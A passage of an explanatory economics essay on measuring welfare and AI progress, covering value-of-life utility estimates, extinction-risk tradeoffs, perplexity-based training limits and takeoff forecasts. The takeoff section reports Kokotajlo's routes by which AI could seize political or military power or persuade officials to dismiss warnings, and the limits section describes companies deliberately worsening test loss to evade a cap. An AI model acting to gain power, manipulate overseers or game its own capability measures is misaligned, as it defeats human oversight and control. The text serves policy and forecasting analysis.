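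VSL = W ÷ M, or W = VSL × M.

We can't observe M, but interest rates show how quickly it changes. A dollar saved today becomes 1 + i dollars next year, where i is the interest rate. People also count next year's utility for slightly less than this year's, by a rate of time preference ρ. If someone is saving the right amount, they can't gain by saving one dollar more or less, so

M₀ = (1 + i) × M₁ ÷ (1 + ρ).

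Economists call this the Euler equation. It implies that M grows by about ρ − i a year. If a person with a time preference of 1 percent is content to save at 5 percent interest, they must expect an extra dollar to be worth about 4 percent less to them next year. Putting the two results together,

growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i.

Inflation cancels out because it raises the growth of the VSL and the interest rate equally, so this method needs no deflator. It also needs no list of goods. Better medicine, free apps and cleaner air all count to the extent that they make people willing to pay more to avoid dying. Even the end of the dictatorship would count, because it would have the same effect.

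For 1940 to 1980, Trammell and Jones take the VSL from the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who used census data to estimate the extra pay for dangerous jobs each decade. For 2024, they use the US Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million. They assume a time preference of 1 percent. They set the interest rate one percentage point above the rate on Treasury bills (short-term government debt), because investors accept a low return on these bills for their convenience.

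| Percent a year | Growth of VSL | + time preference | − interest rate | = growth of lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–50 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–60 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–70 | 11.5 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–80 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Growth of 2.3 percent a year for 84 years makes lifetime utility about seven times as high. If the VSL instead rose in proportion to income, lifetime utility is about five times as high. The usual method, which puts real consumption into a fixed logarithmic utility function, gives a factor of 1.9, or 2.4 after allowing for longer lives.

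These figures come from March 2026 slides that Trammell and Jones marked as preliminary and incomplete. Their later working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) has similar results. In the abstract, they write that utility "may have risen by more than a factor of five", compared with roughly a doubling by the usual method. Faster, Please! gives the paper's range as five- to sevenfold and quotes its description of the calculation as "just suggestive".

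In the table, utility rises almost ninefold by 1980, then falls by about a fifth over the next 44 years, even though those years brought the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. The most likely cause is the VSL data, because Costa and Kahn studied men aged 18 to 30, while the government figure for 2024 covers everyone and comes from different methods. Trammell warned in his earlier post that extending the series to the present might not teach us much for this reason. The method is therefore weakest for the years in which digital technology spread, which matter most for judging how it might measure AI.

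### How much the answer depends on the interest rate

Over 84 years, an error of one percentage point in the growth of the VSL, the rate of time preference or the interest rate changes the total by a factor of about 2.3. The next table shows lifetime utility in 2024 as a multiple of its 1940 level. The last two figures in the middle column extend Trammell and Jones's calculation using the same formula.

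| Interest rate used | VSL from wages and the 2024 government figure | VSL in proportion to income |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 16.1 | 11.9 |
| 1 point higher (their choice) | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 points higher | 0.6 | 0.4 |

According to the NBER abstract, utility would have fallen by more than half if the right interest rate were 4 points above the Treasury bill rate. This matches the right-hand column. With the wage-based series, utility would have fallen by about 44 percent, which is still absurd for a period in which Americans gained antibiotics and their utility about doubled by the usual measure.

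Nobody knows which rate to use, because shares have returned far more than Treasury bills and economists have never fully explained why. If people can earn several percentage points more by taking a risk they hardly mind, the Treasury bill rate understates how quickly their marginal utility falls. Trammell and Jones say that allowing for risk can make utility growth negative, and that they are still working on the problem.

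Trammell tested the sensitivity of his estimate for 1940 to 1980, when the VSL estimates are at least consistent with each other. He assumed that savers had no time preference and could earn about 7 percent a year without risk, enough to double their money every decade. Utility still rose 61 percent, compared with 46 percent by the usual method. The size of the difference depends on the assumptions, but the finding that utility grew faster than the usual method implies is fairly robust for those 40 years.

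Another assumption instead makes the estimated rise smaller. Savers may die before they can spend their money, which should make saving less attractive, but Trammell and Jones assume that they can buy annuities that pay survivors just enough extra to compensate. Without annuities, their sevenfold rise becomes about seventeenfold.

### Did people come to enjoy life more or fear death more?

Even with perfect data, W would measure how much better people think life is than death. Faster, Please! quotes Trammell and Jones's caveat that the VSL may have risen because fewer people believe in heaven, or because more want to stay alive for the sake of others. Trammell adds that people may have come to overestimate the dangers of some jobs. He thinks several of these factors may each explain part of the gap between the two methods.

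*The Rising Premium of Life Part 2* gives a 35 percent probability to the idea that people have become more averse to risk and loss in general. Health spending per person in rich countries has grown about 13.5-fold since 1950 after inflation, while income has grown about fourfold. Better medicine and richer patients might explain that growth. It is harder to explain by income why parents have stopped letting their children roam the neighbourhood, since this saves them no money and rich children in 1970 had more freedom than poor children have today. The post also notes that much of the research on dangerous jobs dates from the 1970s to the 1990s, and that few people still do jobs with serious physical risks.

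If fear of death has grown for reasons unrelated to the quality of life, the VSL method overstates progress. Other evidence suggests that the usual method understates progress. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) reports on a study by two MIT researchers, who used AI to read nearly a century of Sears mail-order catalogues. After adjusting for quality, they found that consumption of goods rose 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, rather than 10.3-fold. The study covers only goods and finds especially fast growth before the Second World War, so it can't confirm a fivefold rise in utility since 1940. But it does show that official price indices can miss large improvements in quality.

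### Why a ceiling on utility matters for AI

To predict how much an AI boom would improve people's lives, we need to know how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Economists often assume that a 1 percent rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by γ percent, where γ is a constant. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and has no upper limit. When γ is greater than 1, utility is

u = ū − c^(1−γ) ÷ (γ − 1),

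which never exceeds ū, even if consumption is infinite.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption of $40,000. If we count today's consumption as 1, today's utility is therefore 6 for every value of γ. The formula then gives utility at other levels of consumption.

| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
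| Today's | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times today's | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.0 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, infinite consumption would raise a person's utility by a sixth, and doubling consumption would provide half of that gain. Decades of 30 percent annual GDP growth would therefore raise utility little more than the first few years would. By contrast, doubling people's lifespans would double their lifetime utility, before any discounting.

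Trammell and Jones object to treating the ceiling on utility as fixed. The goods available today may limit how much utility a person can get, but a new good can raise that limit, as string quartets did in Trammell's example. They open their paper with Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, who died at 58 of an infection that $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today (quoted by Faster, Please!). More of what he could already buy would have done very little for him. The same may be true of someone in 2050 who has unlimited supplies of everything on sale in 2026. Much of AI's effect on utility would then depend on whether it invents new things or mass-produces old ones, and we can't tell which from growth in real consumption.

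If utility has a fixed ceiling, people should also become more cautious as they get richer. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2011) showed that the value of life can rise faster than consumption, which makes it optimal to give up some growth for safety, and in some cases all of it. When γ is 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 times yearly consumption. Trammell replies that the VSL could instead fall if new goods give people enough new reasons to want money, because marginal utility could then rise faster than utility.

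### How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

The shape of the utility function matters most when AI might kill everyone. In the simpler of Jones's two models, society can use an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a probability δ of causing human extinction in each year of use. Let v be the value of a year of life, in multiples of yearly consumption. Society should keep using the AI as long as the expected loss of life, δ × v, is less than the gain in consumption, g, so it should stop when v reaches g ÷ δ.

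Suppose that g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, so the AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10.

| γ | Years of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich if it survives. If the risk were 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, society should never turn the AI on, for every γ in the table, because v is already above 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up". He also notes that poorer people would accept more risk. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would want to use the AI even at a 2 percent risk.

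His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, everyone may die at once, but if they don't, consumption grows 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking, both when AI halves ordinary death rates and when it leaves them unchanged.

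| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If utility has no ceiling, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing. With a ceiling, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10 percent growth. Longer lives matter much more because they add whole years of utility, and a lower risk of ordinary death directly offsets a risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise finds that, with realistic risk aversion, its case for caution fails only if utility has no ceiling.

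A rising ceiling would be another exception. Suppose that γ is 2 and that AI, besides raising growth to 10 percent, immediately raises the ceiling from 7 to 10.5 by inventing new goods. In Jones's second model, the acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 percent to 37 percent, even if no one lives longer. If ordinary progress would have raised the ceiling by the same amount 30 years later, the acceptable risk is about 19 percent. The value of new goods could matter more to this decision than the difference between 10 percent growth and infinite consumption, but it is much harder to estimate.

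The value of a year of life is also uncertain. The economist Kip Viscusi's latest estimates from the American labour market put it at $600,000 to $800,000, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). Part of the difference from Jones's $250,000 comes from discounting. Jones divides $10 million equally over 40 years, but if each year counts for 3 percent less than the one before, the same sum implies about $430,000 a year. With the consumption Jones assumes, Viscusi's figures would make v about 15 to 20. The acceptable risk for 10 percent growth would then fall from 4.9 percent to about 2 percent with γ at 2. In the simpler model, society should then refuse to use the AI even with logarithmic utility and a risk of 1 percent a year.

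Putting more weight on future generations can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. With γ at 2, Jones finds that it lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction then destroys more value. If AI also halves death rates, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because longer lives benefit an enormous number of future people and, with a constant birth rate, make the population larger.

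All of these figures rest on the assumption that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. He leaves out the option of waiting. If safety research could reduce the danger, it might be best to delay using the AI even when the risk is low enough to accept today.

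## Whether measures built for policy can predict AI's course

A government could use Jones's calculations to decide how much danger to accept in return for faster growth, but someone would first have to predict the growth and the danger. Economists developed surplus, and many of their measures of utility, to choose between policies. Wentworth argued that surplus is, for that reason, a poor guide to the future of AI.

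### A suggestion to replace GDP with surplus

The argument began in the comments on Wentworth's post about apples and brass. A reader observed that valuing modern transistors at 1950s prices overstates their value, while using current prices understates it. The reader suggested adding up what people would pay for each successive unit, which gives something close to social surplus.

Wentworth agreed that this was the right way to estimate surplus, but doubted that surplus was the right thing to estimate. His reasoning was roughly as follows:

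1. Economists use social surplus because they think policy should increase it.
2. A measure chosen for that purpose has no special claim to work for other purposes.
3. Predicting AI's path from how smoothly past technologies made their impact is another purpose.
4. Social surplus is therefore a poor basis for that prediction.

The reader replied that they hadn't thought about forecasting AI and only wanted a version of GDP growth that didn't depend on the choice of base year. Surplus doesn't fully solve that problem either, because the surpluses of products that substitute for or complement each other don't add up to a total for the whole economy.

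The history of benefit-cost analysis supports the first premise. In 1971 the economist Arnold Harberger asked his colleagues to agree on three conventions for judging projects: the price a buyer would pay for a unit measures its value to the buyer, the price a seller would accept measures its value to the seller, and analysts should add up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Like the Kaldor-Hicks test, these conventions help rank options, but they don't explain what makes surplus rise or fall over time.

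But the conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. They show only that a measure's success in policy is no evidence that it will succeed in forecasting. That applies equally to GDP, which governments adopted to manage downturns. Kuznets gave a similar warning in 1934, though he was worried about people judging welfare by a measure of output, and Wentworth about their using a measure of welfare to predict technology.

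Only testing can show whether a measure forecasts well, whatever it was built for. Governments count new claims for unemployment benefit because they have to pay them, yet economists watch the count for early signs of recession. Economists also watch for long-term interest rates falling below short-term ones, although lenders set those rates to make money. No one can yet test whether the surplus from AI predicts its course, because the estimates go back only to 2024 and two published figures for that year differ by a factor of two.

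### What a forecasting measure needs

A forecaster needs a measure whose relation to its causes stays the same. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. For example, unemployment had tended to be low in years of high inflation, but if a government allowed more inflation in order to create jobs, workers would come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and the extra jobs would disappear. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to AI too. If a government required every school to use chatbots, people might demand more money to give them up even if the chatbots had not improved.

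The measure must also respond to the event being forecast, preferably early enough for someone to act. A measure that rises only after AI has transformed the economy can help historians study the change, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

Finally, people shouldn't be able to change the measure without changing what it is supposed to represent. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique are both about how people respond when someone acts on a measure, while Wentworth's argument is about why economists chose the measure. A measure designed for forecasting could therefore pass Wentworth's test and still fail Goodhart's.

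The grades below are rough judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| | Surplus | Real output | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable relation to causes | Unknown | Moderate | Weak |
| Sensitivity to a jump in AI | Strong for consumer products | Depends on AI's share of spending | Depends on whether new goods raise the ceiling |
| Early movement | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak | Strong | Weak |

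Surplus gets its good grade for moving early because the Stanford estimate rose by almost half in eight months, while economists could find only small effects on productivity. But the surveys cover only products that consumers can already use, so a model that an AI company keeps for its own research adds nothing to the estimate, however capable it is. Surveys based on hypothetical choices would also be easy to game, since respondents can exaggerate without consequence if they think a high answer will protect a product they like.

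Real output has the longest record, and a single company would find it hard to distort. It moves early in one respect, because GDP includes data centre construction as it happens, but this spending reflects what investors expect from AI rather than what AI has achieved. The relation between real output and technology also changes when people start spending on new goods.

Utility is the hardest of the three measures to use. Estimates of the value of a statistical life are often made a decade or more apart, and an analyst can turn a large rise in utility into a fall by choosing a different interest rate.

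### The parts of surplus that drive investment and adoption

Surplus may predict AI's course better than its origins in policy suggest, because some of its parts cause technical progress. Companies invest in AI when they expect profit, which is closely related to producer surplus. People adopt AI when it is worth more to them than it costs, which gives them consumer surplus.

Social surplus can still mislead a forecaster about whether a technology will be developed. Suppose a firm could develop the better translation model for $2.5 million. If translations then sold for $10, buyers would gain $3.25 million, so the project would increase social surplus. But even if no one could copy the model, the most the firm could earn from this market is about $2.03 million, less than the development cost, by charging $55 and selling 45,000 translations. If rivals copied it immediately, the firm would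 earn nothing. A forecaster using social surplus would predict that someone will develop the model, while one using profit would predict that no one will. Social surplus can also lead a forecaster to miss a technology that will be developed, because a company can profit by taking customers from a rival without adding much to social surplus.

Adding up consumer surplus also discards information that a forecaster needs. At $10 a translation, the original market has a consumer surplus of $4.05 million. A market in which 40,500 people would each pay up to $110 and no one else wants a translation has the same surplus. If the price falls to $5, the original market gains 5,000 customers and the other gains none. A forecaster could predict this difference from the two demand curves, but not from the surpluses at $10, which are equal.

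Even if economists had good estimates of surplus for past technologies, smooth growth in surplus would not show that the technologies had improved smoothly. An AI product might suddenly become worth $100 a month to each user and then never improve. If it had 10 million users in the first year, 20 million in the second and 35 million in the third as people gradually learned about it, yearly surplus would rise from $12 billion to $24 billion and then to $42 billion. The Stanford estimates mix growth in the number of users with changes in how much each user values AI.

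Wentworth was probably right to doubt surplus for his purpose, but not because it was built for policy. A forecaster of investment or adoption should still study expected profits and demand curves, which economists also need to estimate surplus.

### What a smooth GDP curve can show

Wentworth raised the question of smoothness because some people expect progress in AI to be gradual, given that American GDP has grown fairly steadily for a long time through several upheavals in technology. He answered that real GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because whatever AI had not made cheap would dominate the total. His example, paintings by the old masters, is a poor one because GDP counts only current production. With chain-weighting, his answer works only for goods that take a shrinking share of spending as they get cheaper.

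A more general approach is to ask how much more likely a smooth curve is if technology advances smoothly than if it jumps. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Someone who starts with even odds and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move to odds of 3 to 1. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change their odds.

Suppose AI suddenly becomes good enough to raise output by 10 percent, about the gain from the thousandfold fall in price when people did not readily substitute. If firms take ten years to adopt it, it adds just under 1 percentage point to growth each year. Since the Second World War, yearly growth in American real GDP has typically differed from its average by about 2 points, so a rise of that size in any one year could easily be an ordinary boom.

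The table shows what happens if a forecaster compares average growth during the years of adoption with average growth over the previous decade, and calls the curve smooth unless the difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If technology advances steadily, the curve will look smooth 95 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is this 95 percent divided by the chance that the curve looks smooth after a jump.

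| Total gain from the jump | Years of adoption | Points added to yearly growth | Chance the curve looks smooth | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10.0 | 0.2% | 380 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.5 | 91% | 1.05 |
| 25% | 10 | 2.3 | 29% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 4.1 | 0.4% | 250 |

For a jump in technology that raises output by 10 percent over ten years, a smooth output curve should raise someone's confidence that technology advanced smoothly from 50 percent to only 54 percent. Wentworth was right about jumps of this size. But a smooth decade is very strong evidence against a jump that raised output by half in that time. The calculation treats each year's growth as independent of the last. If booms and slumps tend to persist for several years, all the likelihood ratios are closer to 1.

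Many sudden advances can also add up to a smooth total. Imagine an economy in which ten inventions arrive in an average year, at random times, and each immediately raises output by 0.2 percent. Growth averages 2 percent a year and typically varies by only 0.6 percentage points, which is steadier than real American growth, even though nothing in this economy improves gradually. The historical curve suggests that no single invention has been large enough, and spread quickly enough, to stand out. That is a reason to expect future GDP to be smooth, but a much weaker reason to expect AI's abilities to improve smoothly.

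In some cases a sudden advance could affect GDP less than a gradual one. Another reader of Wentworth's post imagined a pill that gives everyone 30 more years of healthy life. If the pill starts out very expensive and slowly becomes affordable, it adds a great deal to GDP. If it sells for almost nothing from the start, it adds little directly, and GDP may even fall because people need much less health care. Healthier people would eventually work longer and raise output, but in the first few years a smooth GDP curve could be more likely if the pill was cheap from the start than if its price fell slowly.

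Evidence about individual technologies avoids these problems. A third reader relied on the observation that in many industries, improvements tend to come in small steps once the first version works. This is more relevant to AI than the GDP curve, but it applies only if AI resembles those industries, and none of them made products that could do research on their own successors. Using this evidence also requires a way to measure AI's improvement directly.

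### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026 OpenAI published a direct measure of this kind and proposed using it for policy. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, equivalent to choosing among two or three equally likely tokens.

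In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

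OpenAI's data cover 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, including one used only internally, all tested on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. One year at the new pace brings as much improvement as seven at the old one. Real GDP has not accelerated comparably, so a forecaster who relied on output would have seen no sign of the change.

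However, the change may not be a sevenfold acceleration in AI as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but almost entirely through later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out because OpenAI used little test data. So whether AI has advanced smoothly depends on the choice of measure, even when no prices are involved.

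OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the proposal on 30 November, calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to those that didn't.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the rival AI company Anthropic, replied on its behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. His objection was the reverse of Wentworth's doubt that a measure chosen for policy would work for forecasting.

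He first objects that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for doing them well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
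| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. A forecaster can still use that minimum, but a regulator who wants to stop models from becoming too capable needs the maximum.

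The second problem is that companies could game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan thinks companies could change their training so that loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and so does badly on any test text containing it. Suppose a model predicts 1 percent of the test tokens almost perfectly, and its developer trains it to give each of them a probability of one in a million instead. Its average loss rises by 0.01 × ln 1,000,000, or about 0.14, which would hide more than ten months of progress at the 2026 pace.

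Perplexity can be gamed, but how much that matters depends on the alternatives. Larsen and colleagues think it is harder to game than a company's promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a definite number. Davidmanheim also thinks it is harder to game than most plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its own results on a known test.

Companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare even if no one cheats. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If the losses on each token of a passage add up to 90, the average is 0.90 over 100 tokens but 0.69 over 130, which is inside the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this problem, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments are easy.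 Companies would still need to use the same test text.

Kaplan's remaining objection is an instance of the Lucas critique. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, so models would be more capable at a given loss than before. Forecasts based on the past relation between loss and ability would then be too low. Kaplan also believes this shift could be dangerous, because reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions.

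He would supplement loss with a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the results. Goodhart's law also applies to these measures, since a company could train a model to do badly on a capability test. Auditors who could inspect the training would have a better chance of noticing this.

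If governments or companies adopt such limits, forecasters will need some measures that no limit depends on. The national accounts and surveys of surplus are slow and imprecise, but AI companies have little reason to distort them as long as no rule refers to them.

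## Which measure fits which question about transformative AI

Forecasters have mostly used growth in world output to define transformative AI and to describe how suddenly it might arrive. Almost anything powerful AI could do would eventually affect output. But forecasting when people might lose control of AI, or what will happen to wages, requires other measures, some of which should change years before output does.

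### The case for output

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a widely used report on AI timelines for the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted a definition of transformative AI that didn't depend on what form the AI takes. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she says economic growth rose from about 0.1 percent a year before the industrial revolution to about 1 percent after it. She defined transformative AI as AI that could make growth ten times faster again, which would now mean 20 to 30 percent a year. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she put the economy's current doubling time at about 25 years, so a tenfold acceleration would cut it to about two and a half years.

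Her definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. If regulation or slow adoption prevented this, AI could be transformative in her sense while measured growth stayed at 3 percent. A forecaster who waits for 30 percent growth in the official statistics applies a stricter test than hers.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used output to define takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from having a noticeable effect on the world to having a transformative one. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because slightly weaker AI that raises annual growth to, say, 50 percent should arrive before AI that can double output in a year, probably some years before. He considers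 output a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

History mostly fits his pattern. AI Impacts looked for doublings of world output that did not follow an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, when estimates of output are very rough.

But the test can classify steady progress as a fast takeoff, because AI has little effect on total output until it is a large part of it, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI is 1 percent of the world economy and its output quadruples every year, while everything else grows 3 percent and relative prices stay the same. World output would grow 6, 14, 42 and 113 percent over the next four years. It more than doubles in the fourth year after rising only 79 percent in the four years before, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI's output grew at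 the same rate throughout. If AI's output tripled each year instead, the takeoff would be slow. American spending on AI computing has been rising about 2.4-fold a year, and if AI's output grew at that pace, the takeoff would also be slow.

### Losing control before growth accelerates

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would lead to both that point and faster growth, by which Kokotajlo means about 9 percent a year, but the two might require different abilities and follow them after different delays. For example, if AI that could transform the economy arrived in 2028 and took five years to spread, AI that could take control within a year might arrive as late as 2031 and still do so before growth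 accelerated.

He lists nine ways this could happen, some overlapping. In one group, AI gains political or military power before it transforms the economy. A single AI that costs $1 million a day to run could effectively control a political faction but would be far too expensive to replace many workers. Faster world growth also requires new factories and robots, which take years to build, while Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. An AI might not need to seize power. If it could persuade officials that the researchers warning about it were paranoid, delay would favor it.

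People could also bring about the point of no return with weaker AI. A company or government that dismisses the dangers could use its systems to win the argument over them, or AI persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that no one could agree on safeguards. Kokotajlo also thinks a catastrophe may be easier to cause than an economic boom.

The remaining routes keep advanced AI out of the economy for a while. Rival superpowers might hoard their best systems. Regulation might exclude AI from most industries until it is powerful enough to get around the rules, a possibility Kokotajlo credits to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Or AI might speed up research so much that dangerous systems appear before companies have built the factories to produce earlier inventions.

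Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output did not speed up markedly until around 1850. One reader objected that growth was already unusually fast by 1700, since world population had grown about 0.18 percent a year over the previous two centuries, twice the rate of the five centuries before. Kokotajlo agreed that this weakened his example.

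Kokotajlo would judge takeoff speed by conditions before the point of no return. He asks whether small failures give warning of large ones, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are about the risks, how many projects are near the frontier and how strange the world has already become. These conditions can differ from what Christiano's test implies. In one of his scenarios, an AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to change the economy much. World output later doubles over a four-year period before it doubles within a single year, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test, even though people had lost control with little warning.

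Kokotajlo's conditions are hard to score. He accepted a simpler measure, the market value of leading AI companies, as a much better proxy than world output. Investors pay for expected profits, so market value can change before those profits arrive. But it would not reflect a secret government project, and it doesn't show whether anyone can control the AI.

In the comments, Matthew Barnett supported Kokotajlo with historical evidence that new technologies such as the steam engine and the computer take years to raise productivity and may lower it at first while firms pay for the change. Another reader, Ofer, proposed adding foreseeability to the list, meaning whether influential people expected a transformative ability within the year before it appeared.

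Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano thinks AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy months or years before much better versions exist. This argument works best for software, which companies can release to everyone at once. It is weaker for industries that need new factories, and those industries produce much of world output.

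### Testing what AI can do

Forecasters can test AI systems on tasks instead of waiting for effects to show up in the economy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Its researchers time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then find how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

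Cotra, who now works at METR, uses time horizons in her forecasts. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought that forecast was much too low, because a model released two and a half months after the record-holder had reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that result. METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how much time people would need for them.

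*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on something closer to paid work. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

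The best automation rate was 2.5 percent in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a rate of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. Better models explain only part of the rise. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the July tests added a second AI, which checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The record-holder could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for its rivals. At $150, it would save a client only a quarter of the median project's price.

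Counting projects and weighting them by price can give different rankings, as it does for GDP. In the first round of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 both completed 2.1 percent of projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the fall in the cost of completing all the projects when clients use the cheapest method that works:

autoflation = 1 − (cheapest total cost ÷ total cost with freelancers).

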